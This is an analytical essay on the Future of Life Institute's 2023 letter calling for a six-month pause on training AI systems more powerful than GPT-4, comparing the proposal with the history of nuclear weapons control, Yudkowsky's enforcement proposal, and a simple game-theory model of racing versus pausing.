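# The 2023 Call for a Six-Month AI Pause and the Comparison with Nuclear Weapons Production

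## What the 2023 letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released GPT-4, its newest model, eight days earlier. The institute is an American non-profit, founded in 2014, that works on extreme risks from technology. No leading laboratory agreed to the pause. The letter started an argument about whether anyone can halt a technological race partway through, and people on both sides drew on the history of nuclear weapons. How well that history fits depends on exactly what the institute wanted stopped and which step in making a bomb is the hard one, details often missing from the argument.

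### The terms

The letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". The pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments should "institute a moratorium", which would make the pause compulsory.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), posted nine days after the letter, said that companies could go on selling and running their existing models and that AI research in general could continue. Only a handful of developers had the means to train models more powerful than GPT-4, so only they would have had to stop any work.

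The condition about "all key actors" makes this a mutual pause, in which each party stops because the others do. The staff thought the companies might privately welcome it, because competitive pressure kept them training and a public commitment by everyone would relieve that pressure. "Verifiable" means that outsiders, including rivals, could check that nobody was cheating. The letter includes no method for checking and does not specify who would do it.

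During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors, so that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The phrase comes from criminal trials and sets a very high bar. The precedent cited in the letter's footnote is weaker. Under the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, AI systems must not "pose unreasonable safety risk". A system with a modest, well-understood risk could meet the OECD's standard but fail the letter's.

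The high bar also makes the length of the pause uncertain. "At least 6 months" sets a minimum but no maximum. The Future of Life Institute's policy paper *Policymaking in the Pause* (12 April 2023) described the request as a pause that would last "until they have protocols in place" that meet the standard. If nobody knows how to write such protocols, a pause on those terms has no end date. Critics and defenders of the letter have often had different proposals in mind, either a six-month pause or an indefinite one.

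### Training runs, compute and chips

A language model such as GPT-4 is physically a very large file of numbers. A computer uses those numbers to calculate which word is likely to come next in a text, and repeats the calculation to produce an answer, an essay or a program. The numbers start out random. In a training run, computers work through an enormous body of text, compare the model's predictions with the words that actually follow, and adjust the numbers slightly each time to improve the next prediction. The developer can then copy the finished model at almost no cost. Answering one user's question takes a tiny fraction of the computing that the training took.

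People in the field call this computing power "compute". It comes mainly from specialised chips that do many simple calculations at once and are installed by the thousand in data centres. According to the Future of Life Institute, the most advanced models of early 2023 needed thousands of these chips running for months. OpenAI never published how much compute GPT-4 used, but the policy paper includes an outside estimate of about eight times as much as the next largest model and about seventy times as much as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

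These quantities matter because "more powerful than GPT-4" has no obvious meaning. The Future of Life Institute suggested that regulators could use the total computation in a training run as a proxy for a model's power and apply the pause above some threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the same measure before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 (transcribed in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI*, 2023). He proposed licences for powerful models, and thought a compute threshold was the easiest way to decide which models needed one, though not the most accurate. As researchers find more efficient algorithms, the same compute produces a more capable model, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. Altman preferred to define the threshold by dangerous abilities, such as helping someone create a new biological agent.

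The same chips can train one model, then serve millions of users, then train the next. An order to stop training therefore leaves the chips in place and usable.

### Who signed, and why

The letter argued that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build bigger ones, even though the systems' makers could not understand or reliably control them. The possible consequences it listed ranged from a flood of propaganda and the automation of jobs to machines that "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It said that decisions this important should not rest with "unelected tech leaders".

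The institute's staff wrote the text after consulting several experts, including Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Both signed, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Rachel Bronson, president of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A few signatories worked in the industry, including Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, a maker of image generators, and three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not sign.

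The Future of Life Institute reported 27,565 signatures on 5 May 2023 and later more than 30,000. Some early signatures were fakes that pranksters added after the letter leaked ahead of schedule.

A signature was also weaker evidence of support for a pause than it looked. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories, heard back from 37 and interviewed 21 of those. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Most respondents wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and some hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down. The sample is small and self-selected, but the respondents gave similar answers. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI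 critic who signed, similarly told the Senate that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally".

### Policymaking in the Pause

The policy paper was meant to be useful whether or not the laboratories stopped. In it the Future of Life Institute made seven recommendations to governments:

- independent audits and certification of high-risk systems before release
- regulation of access to compute
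- national AI agencies
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- measures against leaks of models
- more public money for safety research
- standards for labelling AI-generated content

The second recommendation is the one relevant to the nuclear comparison. The staff argued that compute is easier to govern than talent, data or algorithms, because officials can measure it and few companies make the advanced chips. They wanted governments to let developers use large amounts of compute only after a comprehensive risk assessment. To enforce this, regulators would monitor data centres, and software built into the chips would alert them to unauthorised large training runs. Chip suppliers and cloud companies (which rent out computing power) would have to know who their customers were. The United States already required licences to export many advanced chips, but only to certain destinations,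 and companies there had avoided the rule by renting compute from abroad.

None of this was six months' work, as the staff conceded. A pause, they wrote, would "hold the moving target still" while governments began.

### The six months that followed

OpenAI chief Sam Altman said at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology event in April that the company was not training a successor to GPT-4, but in the same answer he complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). In May he told the Senate that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 within six months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023), the company was still nowhere near it in June.

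By its own account, OpenAI trained no GPT-5 during the period the letter covered. This fell short of the pause the institute had requested, because OpenAI made no joint commitment with its rivals and let nobody check, and Altman rejected the principle. At the hearing he said that "the frame of the letter is wrong" and that what mattered was audits and safety standards that a model must pass before training, "not a calendar clock pause". He asked what would happen after everyone had stopped for six months, and whether they would then stop for another six. This objection has some force against a fixed term, but less against a pause that lasts until the protocols exist, which is how the institute had described its request a month earlier.

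At least one laboratory, Google, spent part of the six months training a new family of models. Google (2023) announced on 10 May that its next model, Gemini, was "still in training". In December, Pichai and Hassabis presented Gemini in *Introducing Gemini* as the company's most capable model yet, and ITPro reported in *Google Gemini shows tech giant is still in the generative AI race* that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks. Musk announced his own new AI company, xAI, in July.

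Politicians had little faith in a pause either. "Nobody's pausing," Senator Cory Booker said at the May hearing. "This thing is a race." Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, worried that adversaries would press ahead. Marcus agreed that a pause was unrealistic and argued for holding back the release of models to a hundred million people rather than the research behind them.

Two weeks later Altman did sign a public warning, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) printed it in full. The signatories put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war and wanted reducing it to be a global priority, but they didn't ask anyone to stop anything.

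When the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) listed what had changed: a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress, and meetings at the White House. Marcus, quoted there, said there were no new laws. A year after the letter, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies "have not paused" and if anything had sped up, "with vast investments in infrastructure" for training still larger systems. By then there was more regulation to report, including an American executive order on safety tests and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. Calls to slow down returned in 2026, some from inside the companies.

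### From biology to the bomb

The letter states near its end that "Society has hit pause on other technologies", and a footnote gives four examples, none of them nuclear: human cloning, human germline modification (changes to DNA that children inherit), gain-of-function research (experiments that make a microbe more dangerous or contagious) and eugenics. The main precedent in the Future of Life Institute's FAQs, the 1975 Asilomar conference, is also biological. Scientists who had halted some experiments with recombined DNA agreed there on rules for resuming them.

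The nuclear comparison came from people associated with the letter. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) reports that Bengio used the press conference to urge international discussion of AI "just like we've done for nuclear power and nuclear weapons". Akhil's *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (2023) presented news of the letter alongside the story of the Manhattan Project physicists who petitioned in 1945 against using the bomb on Japan. Replies to the letter, including one by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, took the comparison much further.

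The change of precedent matters because a ban on human cloning prohibits an act without restricting laboratory glassware, whereas nuclear control works largely by restricting a material.

### Fissile material and the four stages of a weapons programme

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. When a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's core, hits certain atoms, they split and release energy and more neutrons, which split more atoms. Material that can sustain this chain reaction in a weapon is called fissile material. With too little of it in one place, too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. Fissile material has no substitute, because even a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its power from fusing light atoms, needs a fission explosion to set it off.

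Neither of the two main fissile materials, highly enriched uranium and plutonium, can be mined in usable form. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope needed. The rest is chemically almost identical and only about one percent heavier, so engineers have to separate the two in many tiny steps, using long chains of machines. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a country has to make it by irradiating uranium in a reactor, then extract it from the intensely radioactive spent fuel in a chemical plant.

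Producing uranium or plutonium for a bomb takes large industrial sites and years of work. The United States spent about two billion dollars on its wartime bomb project, more than four-fifths of it on the complexes at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, where physicists designed and built the bombs, received around 4 percent of the money. A weapon needs only kilograms of this material, which lasts a long time. Plutonium-239, the kind used in weapons, has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

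A weapons programme has four stages, and a government can stop at one without stopping at the others.

| Stage | What happens | An example of the stages coming apart |
|---|---|---|
| Producing material | Plants enrich uranium or make plutonium | Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium and has no weapons |
| Assembling weapons | Engineers shape the material and build it into a device | South Africa built six weapons without an acknowledged nuclear test |
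| Testing | The country explodes a device to learn whether the design works | The United States tested its plutonium design in July 1945, but used its uranium bomb on Hiroshima untested |
| Holding | The armed forces store, maintain and deploy finished weapons | A country can stop testing and keep its whole arsenal |

An agreement on any one stage therefore has to be judged by what it allows to continue. A test ban makes new designs harder to trust but doesn't affect existing warheads. If a country halts assembly but keeps its production plants running, it ends up with fewer weapons than it might have had and a growing stock of the hardest part to make.

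### What the letter left running

The institute asked for a pause only on training runs. For compute, the letter requests only "oversight and tracking" of "large pools of computational capability". Akhil likewise listed better monitoring of hardware among the things the pause would allow time for. The policy paper goes further by setting conditions on access, but neither document asks anyone to make fewer chips or stop building data centres. The letter comes closest when it agrees with an earlier OpenAI statement that the most advanced developers should at some point "limit the rate of growth of compute" used for new models. Even that would not limit how much compute a company may own.

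A laboratory could have complied fully with the pause while ordering chips, collecting data and testing better algorithms on small models. As soon as the pause ended, it could have started a larger training run than the one it had postponed.

How much this matters depends on which stage of nuclear weapons production a training run resembles. It may resemble assembly, the late step that turns a stockpile into a weapon, with chips in the place of plutonium. In that case, the institute proposed the equivalent of stopping assembly while plutonium production continued. But a training run is also the slow and expensive step, and copying the finished model costs almost nothing. That makes training look more like the production of fissile material, with chips as the enrichment machines. On that reading, a pause in training stops the stockpile from growing, although the machines stay in place and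 more keep arriving.

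## What the nuclear comparison is meant to show

In the weeks after the letter appeared, people used the history of nuclear weapons to argue both for stopping AI and for continuing to develop it. They made at least five arguments, which drew on different parts of that history: the scientists who protested in 1945, the Trinity test, the Cold War standoff, laboratory work on plutonium, and the bombing of an Iraqi reactor.

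### Scientists who warned

The Future of Life Institute presented the news of its letter alongside the physicists' protest of 1945, which consisted of two documents, the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition. The institute asked its readers how likely AI laboratories were to pause, given the commercial and geopolitical pressure on them. The underlying argument is roughly as follows. The people who build a dangerous technology understand it before politicians and the public do. Anyone with that early knowledge has a duty to speak up, and those in charge ought to listen. AI researchers should therefore call for restraint now, and the laboratories should heed them.

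Both documents came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) advised the government against an unannounced nuclear attack on Japan. They expected other countries to get the bomb eventually, which would leave the United States badly exposed because so many of its people and factories were in a few large cities. They thought the country's safety would then depend on an international agreement. In a passage that the Nuclear Museum quotes, they argued that an agreement would be easier to reach if the world first saw the bomb demonstrated in "an appropriately selected uninhabited area".

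James Franck, the committee's chairman, took the report to Washington on 12 June, where an aide to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, falsely told him that Stimson was out of town. A panel of senior project scientists disagreed with the report. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they thought no technical demonstration would make Japan surrender and that military use might do more for peace. According to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*, the committee advising President Truman on the bomb met on 21 June and again found no alternative to using it.

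Leo Szilárd, a physicist on Franck's committee, next tried a petition. In the first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, 59 people at the laboratory asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in that phase of the war. Szilárd never submitted it, and softened the text to win more support. The final version, Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), has 69 co-signers and is dated 17 July, the day after the Trinity test. Its signatories accepted that the United States might use the bomb, but only after it had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before the attack on Hiroshima.

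This is an awkward precedent for a pause in development, because both groups wanted limits on the use of a finished weapon. Neither asked anyone to stop making plutonium, assembling bombs or testing them. The nearest equivalent for AI is a limit on releasing models, which Gary Marcus proposed to the Senate but the letter did not request.

The premise about early knowledge holds up better, though only partly. Franck's committee was right that an arms race would follow, but the scientists on the government's panel knew at least as much about the bomb and gave the opposite advice. The two groups disagreed about what would make Japan surrender, and physicists had no special insight into that. Franck's committee partly acknowledged this in the preamble to the Franck Report by disclaiming any authority on national and international policy. AI researchers likewise have no special insight into how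 China would respond to a pause.

Secrecy also made the Chicago scientists' duty more pressing. Glenn Seaborg, another member of the committee, recalled that they felt obliged to speak because so few people knew of the danger. In 2023, by contrast, anyone could try GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute reported that in the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for an option to slow down. Their request is a closer parallel because at least some of them work with models that the public has not seen.

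Scientists can fulfill a duty to warn of a danger without calling for a pause. To justify a pause, they also have to say how severe and how likely the danger is.

### The chance of igniting the atmosphere

A critic of the letter said on LessWrong, a forum where people have long argued about the dangers of AI, that no country could trust its rivals to slow down. Greg C replied, in *All of Greg C's Comments + Replies*, by imagining a Trinity test with about a ten percent chance of igniting the atmosphere. Greg C argued that the choice would then be "we all slow down, or we all die".

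According to this argument, building a sufficiently powerful AI carries a substantial chance of killing everyone, including its makers. A country gains nothing by building such an AI first if the AI kills its people. Each country therefore has a selfish reason to stop, which is why Greg C denied that this was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating.

The ten percent figure is a supposition about AI, and the real figure for Trinity was far lower. Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, had suggested that a bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy released would then heat the neighbouring air until it fused too, and the reaction would spread until the whole atmosphere had burned.

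The fire can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than radiation carries energy away. At the temperatures fusion requires, electrons come loose from their atoms and give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to most of that radiation, so most of the energy escapes without heating the air nearby.

Teller and two colleagues wrote up the comparison in 1946. When they did not know a number, they chose one that exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they came close enough to touch, and that every fusion released the full energy of one of the more violent reactions. They still found that the losses exceeded the gains by a factor of at least 1.6 at every temperature, and wrote that the losses "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions" (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a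 Nuclear Weapon*).

The margin of 1.6 applies only at temperatures of billions of degrees. A bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than fifty metres in radius to that temperature, because in a smaller ball the fast particles from each fusion reaction would escape before transferring their energy to the air. The Trinity bomb fell short of this by a factor of roughly a hundred million.

The physicists had satisfied themselves before the Trinity test that it would not ignite the atmosphere, though the full written argument dates from a year later. Teller remarked in October 1945 that the conclusions before the test had rested on longer extrapolations. The 1946 report ends by allowing a "distant possibility" of some other kind of burning and recommending more work. But the popular story that the scientists went ahead despite fearing they might set the sky on fire is wrong. Alex Zhao, a researcher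 at OpenAI, repeated it in 2026 when supporting the employees' call for a slowdown.

Nobody has a calculation like this for AI, and it isn't clear what one would calculate. Teller and his colleagues knew what air consists of, so they could list the possible reactions. They could also set upper limits on the quantities they had not measured, because nuclei of a given size can collide only so often. An AI system has no agreed equivalent of energy gained and energy lost, and no upper limits to use in place of the unknown quantities. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME about smarter-than-human AI that "we definitely can't calculate in advance what happens when", and that a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing.

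Developers cannot offer the reassurance that the physicists could, and Greg C's ten percent did not come from a calculation either. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he could imagine a story that starts with training GPT-5 and ends with the death of his children. He could just as easily imagine one in which GPT-5 helps to save the world, and he did not see why the first was a thousand times more likely.

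Without a calculation of the risk, the decision depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. At Los Alamos it fell on those who wanted to set off the bomb, and the letter's standard, safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", also places it on those who want to proceed. This rule is sensible only if the catastrophe is plausible to begin with, because a rule that required ruling out implausible catastrophes would stop almost anything.

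Greg C wrote that if GPT-5 could make GPT-6, that would be "game over". OpenAI has since released models under both names without such a catastrophe, but people still directed the work, so this only partly tests the fear. If each new frontier model carried an independent ten percent chance of killing everyone, the chance of twenty in a row being harmless would be only about one in eight. A risk that high per model now looks unlikely for systems of the kind already built. The risk from stronger systems is harder to judge because a more capable AI is a new object. After the Trinity test, by contrast, the effect of another bomb of the same size was predictable because the air and the physics had not changed.

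The comparison also assumes that the disaster would come all at once. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, instead likens AI to nuclear winter, the long cold spell that might follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. The harm would spread through many connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. It could still be a shared catastrophe, since nuclear winter would starve the attacker too. But no single training run would be comparable to the Trinity test, and a ban on the next one would be harder to justify.

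### Neither side could disarm

The anonymous commenter Greg C was answering thought the situation was "exactly like nukes". In the commenter's view, a country without nuclear weapons would have been at the mercy of one that had them, and could have lost fifty million people or more. It could not trust a rival's promise not to build them. If powerful AI gives its owner a similar advantage, no country can safely agree to stop building it.

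The critic went further and said that if either side in the Cold War had pledged not to build the bomb, and the other side's spies had confirmed that it was keeping its word, the other side would "almost certainly" have attacked. The historical record doesn't support that much confidence. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had the bomb, and it did not attack the Soviet Union. This is an imperfect test, because the American arsenal was small for most of that time. But Japan, the only country ever to suffer a nuclear attack, had no bomb to retaliate with.

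The premise about trust is a strong argument against a unilateral pause, but the letter asked for a mutual one. Against a mutual pause, the critic's objection works only if a country could cheat successfully. The critic asked what would happen if a government professed to "see sense" and then opened a secret laboratory. The answer depends on how well others could detect the laboratory. Another commenter, Portia, doubted that Russia and China would agree to a pause, given that sanctions had not stopped Russia's war in Ukraine. Greg C replied that Putin and Xi might be reckless but were not suicidal, which is a reason to expect their agreement only if they also believe that the AI would kill them.

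Nuclear deterrence depends on both sides being able to destroy each other. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did and still built an arsenal that deterred it. But in the LessWrong argument, an opponent of the pause held that even the smallest lead in AI would compound until one party was overwhelmingly ahead, and Greg C agreed even more strongly. If they are right, the AI race would end with a winner rather than a standoff, and the Cold War is a poor guide to it.

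A bomb also does nothing until its owner sets it off. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that superhuman AI "can have no true owner", in which case building it first protects nobody. If he is wrong, and a government can control such a system the way it controls a missile, the deterrence argument is a serious one. Fear that Germany would build a bomb first was enough to start the Manhattan Project.

### Learning by building

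Opponents of the pause also used the nuclear comparison. One anonymous commenter in the thread argued that we know how much plutonium or uranium-235 matters, how pure it has to be and how to detect its production from a distance only because people "built a bunch of them and did a bunch of research". The commenter argued that AI's dangers will likewise become clear only to those who build it, so a pause would "close the lab down before we learn anything".

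The history supports about half of this. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated from theory that a bomb would need about a kilogram of pure uranium-235. A bare sphere of the metal needs about fifty kilograms, but they were right that the amount was kilograms rather than tonnes, and that was enough to prompt governments to act. Scientists at Los Alamos determined the amounts by experiment, bringing pieces of material together until a chain reaction could almost sustain itself. Purity also surprised them in 1944, when they measured the first plutonium from a reactor and found that it contained too much of an isotope that splits spontaneously to work in their simplest bomb design.

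The commenter is right that theory was not enough. But the scientists learned these things before they had exploded a bomb. They needed small amounts of real material, and they needed to stop short of the full reaction. The claim about detection is stronger, because experience running a plutonium plant helps in knowing which gases will leak from someone else's plant.

*AI pause will likely backfire* gives a historical example from AI alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran occasional toy experiments, with results the essay calls "pretty bad". It describes those years as a kind of pause and predicts similar results from another one.

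The comparison with those years is loose, because AI researchers would still have had GPT-4 and smaller models to work on, much as the Los Alamos scientists had amounts of fissile material too small to explode. But they could not have seen how a larger model behaves, which matters if safety results from small models don't carry over to large ones. In nuclear physics, results from small amounts carried over well because a neutron behaves the same way in a small lump of uranium as in a large one, but researchers have no comparable law for AI.

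Building quickly can also get in the way of learning. Aaronson was puzzled by the choice of six months until a colleague explained why he had signed. Academics had started writing papers on the safety of ChatGPT, GPT-4 made the work obsolete a few months later, and they expected GPT-5 to do the same. Aaronson joked that six months might not save civilisation but would be just enough to get papers into conferences. The colleague's complaint is still serious, because laboratories learn from a model by studying it, and laboratories in a race don't have time to do that.

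Learning from mistakes also requires that somebody survive them. Two Los Alamos scientists died after experiments with a plutonium core went wrong in 1945 and 1946, and their colleagues changed the procedures. Yudkowsky objected in TIME that a mistake with superhuman AI would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Anyone who wants to learn by building AI has to assume that failures will stay small, at least until people know how to prevent large ones.

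### A ban backed by force

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. In his article, which came out on 29 March 2023, he called a six-month moratorium better than none but thought it asked for far too little. His own argument has four premises:

1. Under anything like present conditions, a sufficiently powerful AI will kill everyone, whoever builds it.
2. Making such a system safe could well take thirty years or more, and a failed first attempt leaves no second one.
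3. Training it requires large clusters of chips, which other countries can find and destroy.
4. Countries that understood this would accept some risk of war to prevent it.

He concluded that the world needed an indefinite ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He wanted countries to shut down the big chip clusters, track every such chip sold, and cap the compute used for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, he wrote, the members should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

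In the article, Yudkowsky called on governments to declare that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange. He also wanted allied nuclear powers to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if necessary to stop large training runs.

Many readers took this as a call to use nuclear weapons against countries that refused to sign. In a note he added on 31 March, Yudkowsky replied that he meant conventional strikes on data centres, which governments should carry out even if the country had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. He still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. The article's text supports his account. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, leaves out what he proposed, but he did rank advanced AI as the worse danger.

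The first premise is again a shared catastrophe, but with near certainty instead of Greg C's ten percent. The premise has to be that strong because the policy itself adds to the risk of nuclear war. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one percent might want a ban but still oppose bombing a nuclear power to enforce it.

One critic, who had taken Yudkowsky to be proposing nuclear blackmail, asked readers to imagine China giving the United States three months to disband OpenAI or face a nuclear attack. Washington would almost certainly refuse, since giving in would invite further demands. A threat of ordinary airstrikes is easier to believe, but pride and the fear of further demands would still be reasons to refuse. Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to adopt his plan, but he argued that the allies should say well in advance what they would attack and why, because wars start when governments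 misjudge each other.

He cited as a precedent Osirak, the unfinished Iraqi reactor that Israel bombed in 1981. He thought that without the raid, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The case fits his proposal less well than he suggested. It shows that a government will bomb a building for fear of what it might later produce, but it is not an example of a coalition enforcing a treaty. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and Israel, which had not, attacked it alone. The United Nations Security Council condemned the raid, and historians disagree about whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb or drove the programme underground.

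A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* objected to the idea that the only alternative to an unworkable pause was a totalitarian world government. The commenter pointed out that people had said the same about plans to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and that the world had mostly contained those weapons without one.

### A coherent reason to stop

Aaronson was spending that year at OpenAI, working on the theory of AI safety, but he wrote only for himself. He was open to a pause, and said that one major human tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough to persuade him. He also accepted that advanced AI could eventually need the same sort of safeguards as nuclear weapons. Before signing, he wanted to know whether the case for a pause would have applied equally to the printing press, radio or the internet, and whether the signatories had been ridiculing GPT as a toy until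 the week before. He also asked why the pause should last six months and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume.

Aaronson thought Yudkowsky could answer all four questions. Yudkowsky would say that AI differs from the printing press because it could become to us what we are to orangutans, and that six months is too short but better than nothing. He would allow training to resume once people understand the systems well enough to explain mathematically why they will do no harm. He would call GPT-4 impressive, and frightening for that reason. Aaronson did not share these views but found them consistent. He was confused by signatories who played down both GPT's abilities and the talk of apocalypse but still wanted a pause.

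Aaronson's first question was whether AI poses a near-term risk without parallel in history, "or perhaps approximated only by the risk of nuclear weapons". The nuclear comparison depends on the answer. Many technologies have caused harm that nobody foresaw, yet few people wish that governments had halted them. The comparison helps supporters of a pause because nuclear weapons are the one case where almost everyone agrees that ordinary trial and error is not acceptable. A real chance of killing everyone would put AI in that class, but a duty to warn does not, since people could have warned about radio as well.

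His question about consistency is weaker than it looks, because a signatory might reasonably think GPT-4 unreliable and still worry about companies putting it into everything. But that worry is a reason for rules on how companies use the model, and the comparison with nuclear weapons adds little to it.

### What each argument depends on

Because the arguments use different parts of the nuclear record, different findings about AI would defeat them.

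| Argument | What it depends on | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists should warn and be heeded | Insiders see the danger sooner or more clearly | Evidence that insiders judge the danger no better than outsiders |
| Shared catastrophe | A substantial chance that AI kills its makers along with everyone else | A convincing upper limit on that chance, like the one for igniting the air |
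| Deterrence | A large advantage for whoever has AI alone, and rivals who can cheat unseen | Reliable detection of cheating, or proof that the owner could not control the system |
| Learning by building | Dangers that show up only in larger models, in failures small enough to survive | Safety results from existing models that hold for larger ones |
| A ban backed by force | Training sites that are large enough to find and states willing to attack them | Dangerous systems that need only a little ordinary hardware |

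The Trinity physicists did not gamble with the atmosphere, but correcting that story does not refute Greg C's argument, which depends on a risk from AI. Good methods for detecting secret training runs would answer much of the deterrence argument, but they would not settle whether researchers can learn enough from existing models.

The case for a ban depends heavily on the risk of a catastrophe that would affect everyone, so Yudkowsky would lose his reason for risking nuclear war if the chance of extinction were shown to be low at most. Some reasons for a ban would remain, just as governments have reasons to restrict plutonium without believing that a single bomb would end the world.

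## Pausing alone and pausing together

Whether a pause would be wise depends largely on who else is pausing. In a unilateral pause, one company or country stops regardless of what its rivals do. In a conditional pause, it promises to stop if a condition is met, usually that its rivals stop too, and continues until then. In a mutual pause, which is what the letter asked for, all the main parties stop together under an agreement.

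But a pause that binds all the competing companies in one country can still leave other countries free to continue. The letter's fallback was a government moratorium, and a government can bind only the companies within its reach. The cut-off at GPT-4 also favored countries that were behind. A Chinese laboratory with weaker models could have respected it while training models up to GPT-4's level, and Chinese chipmakers could have kept catching up. The letter did not call for American self-restraint alone, but people who read it that way had a point about its likely effect.

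### Two parties in a race

A small worked example shows when pausing makes sense. Two parties, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to race or pause. Each values its own safe victory at 1 and a catastrophe, which would hit both of them, at 0. A safe victory for the rival is worth b, a number in between. If p is the chance of catastrophe and w is the party's chance of winning the race, its expected payoff is

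(1 − p)(w + (1 − w)b)

The first bracket is the chance that no catastrophe happens. The second is the party's expected payoff in that case, where winning is worth 1 and the rival winning is worth b.

If both parties race or both pause, w is 0.5. If only one pauses, w is 0.9 for the party that races and 0.1 for the party that pauses. If both pause, p is 0.1, because even careful developers can fail. The other numbers differ between three cases. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

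| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a rival's safe victory (b) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Chance of catastrophe if both race | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of catastrophe if one races | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Payoff if both pause** | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| **Payoff if both race** | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| **Payoff to a lone racer** | 0.752 | 0.564 | 0.588 |
| **Payoff to a lone pauser** | 0.368 | 0.276 | 0.492 |

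The lone racer in case A, for example, gets 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.752.

In case A, each party does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 0.752 instead of 0.63 if the rival pauses, and 0.49 instead of 0.368 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 0.49, though both would prefer the 0.63 from pausing together. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Greg C thought did not apply to AI. Yet a party in case A does better by breaking a mutual pause, even though this adds ten percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, as large a risk as the one Greg C imagined.

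Case B has higher risks. Pausing is now the better reply to a rival that pauses (0.63 against 0.564), but racing is still very slightly better against a rival that races (0.28 against 0.276). Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither party wants to cheat on a working agreement or be the only one keeping it, so each will pause if it is sure enough that the other will too.

Case C keeps those risks but doubles b, so losing to the rival matters much less. Pausing is then better than racing whatever the rival does (0.81 versus 0.588 if the rival pauses, and 0.492 versus 0.36 if it races). A party in this position should therefore pause even if its rival does not.

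### What moves the answer

How much a party minds losing matters as much as how dangerous it thinks the race is. Given the risks in cases B and C, the parties face a prisoner's dilemma if b is below about 0.23 and an assurance game if it is between there and about 0.41. Above that, each should pause regardless of what the other does. Given the milder risks in case A, b has to exceed about 0.73 for pausing to be worthwhile at all. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction has a b of zero, and would find cheating on a mutual pause worthwhile unless cheating carried more than a 50 percent chance of catastrophe.

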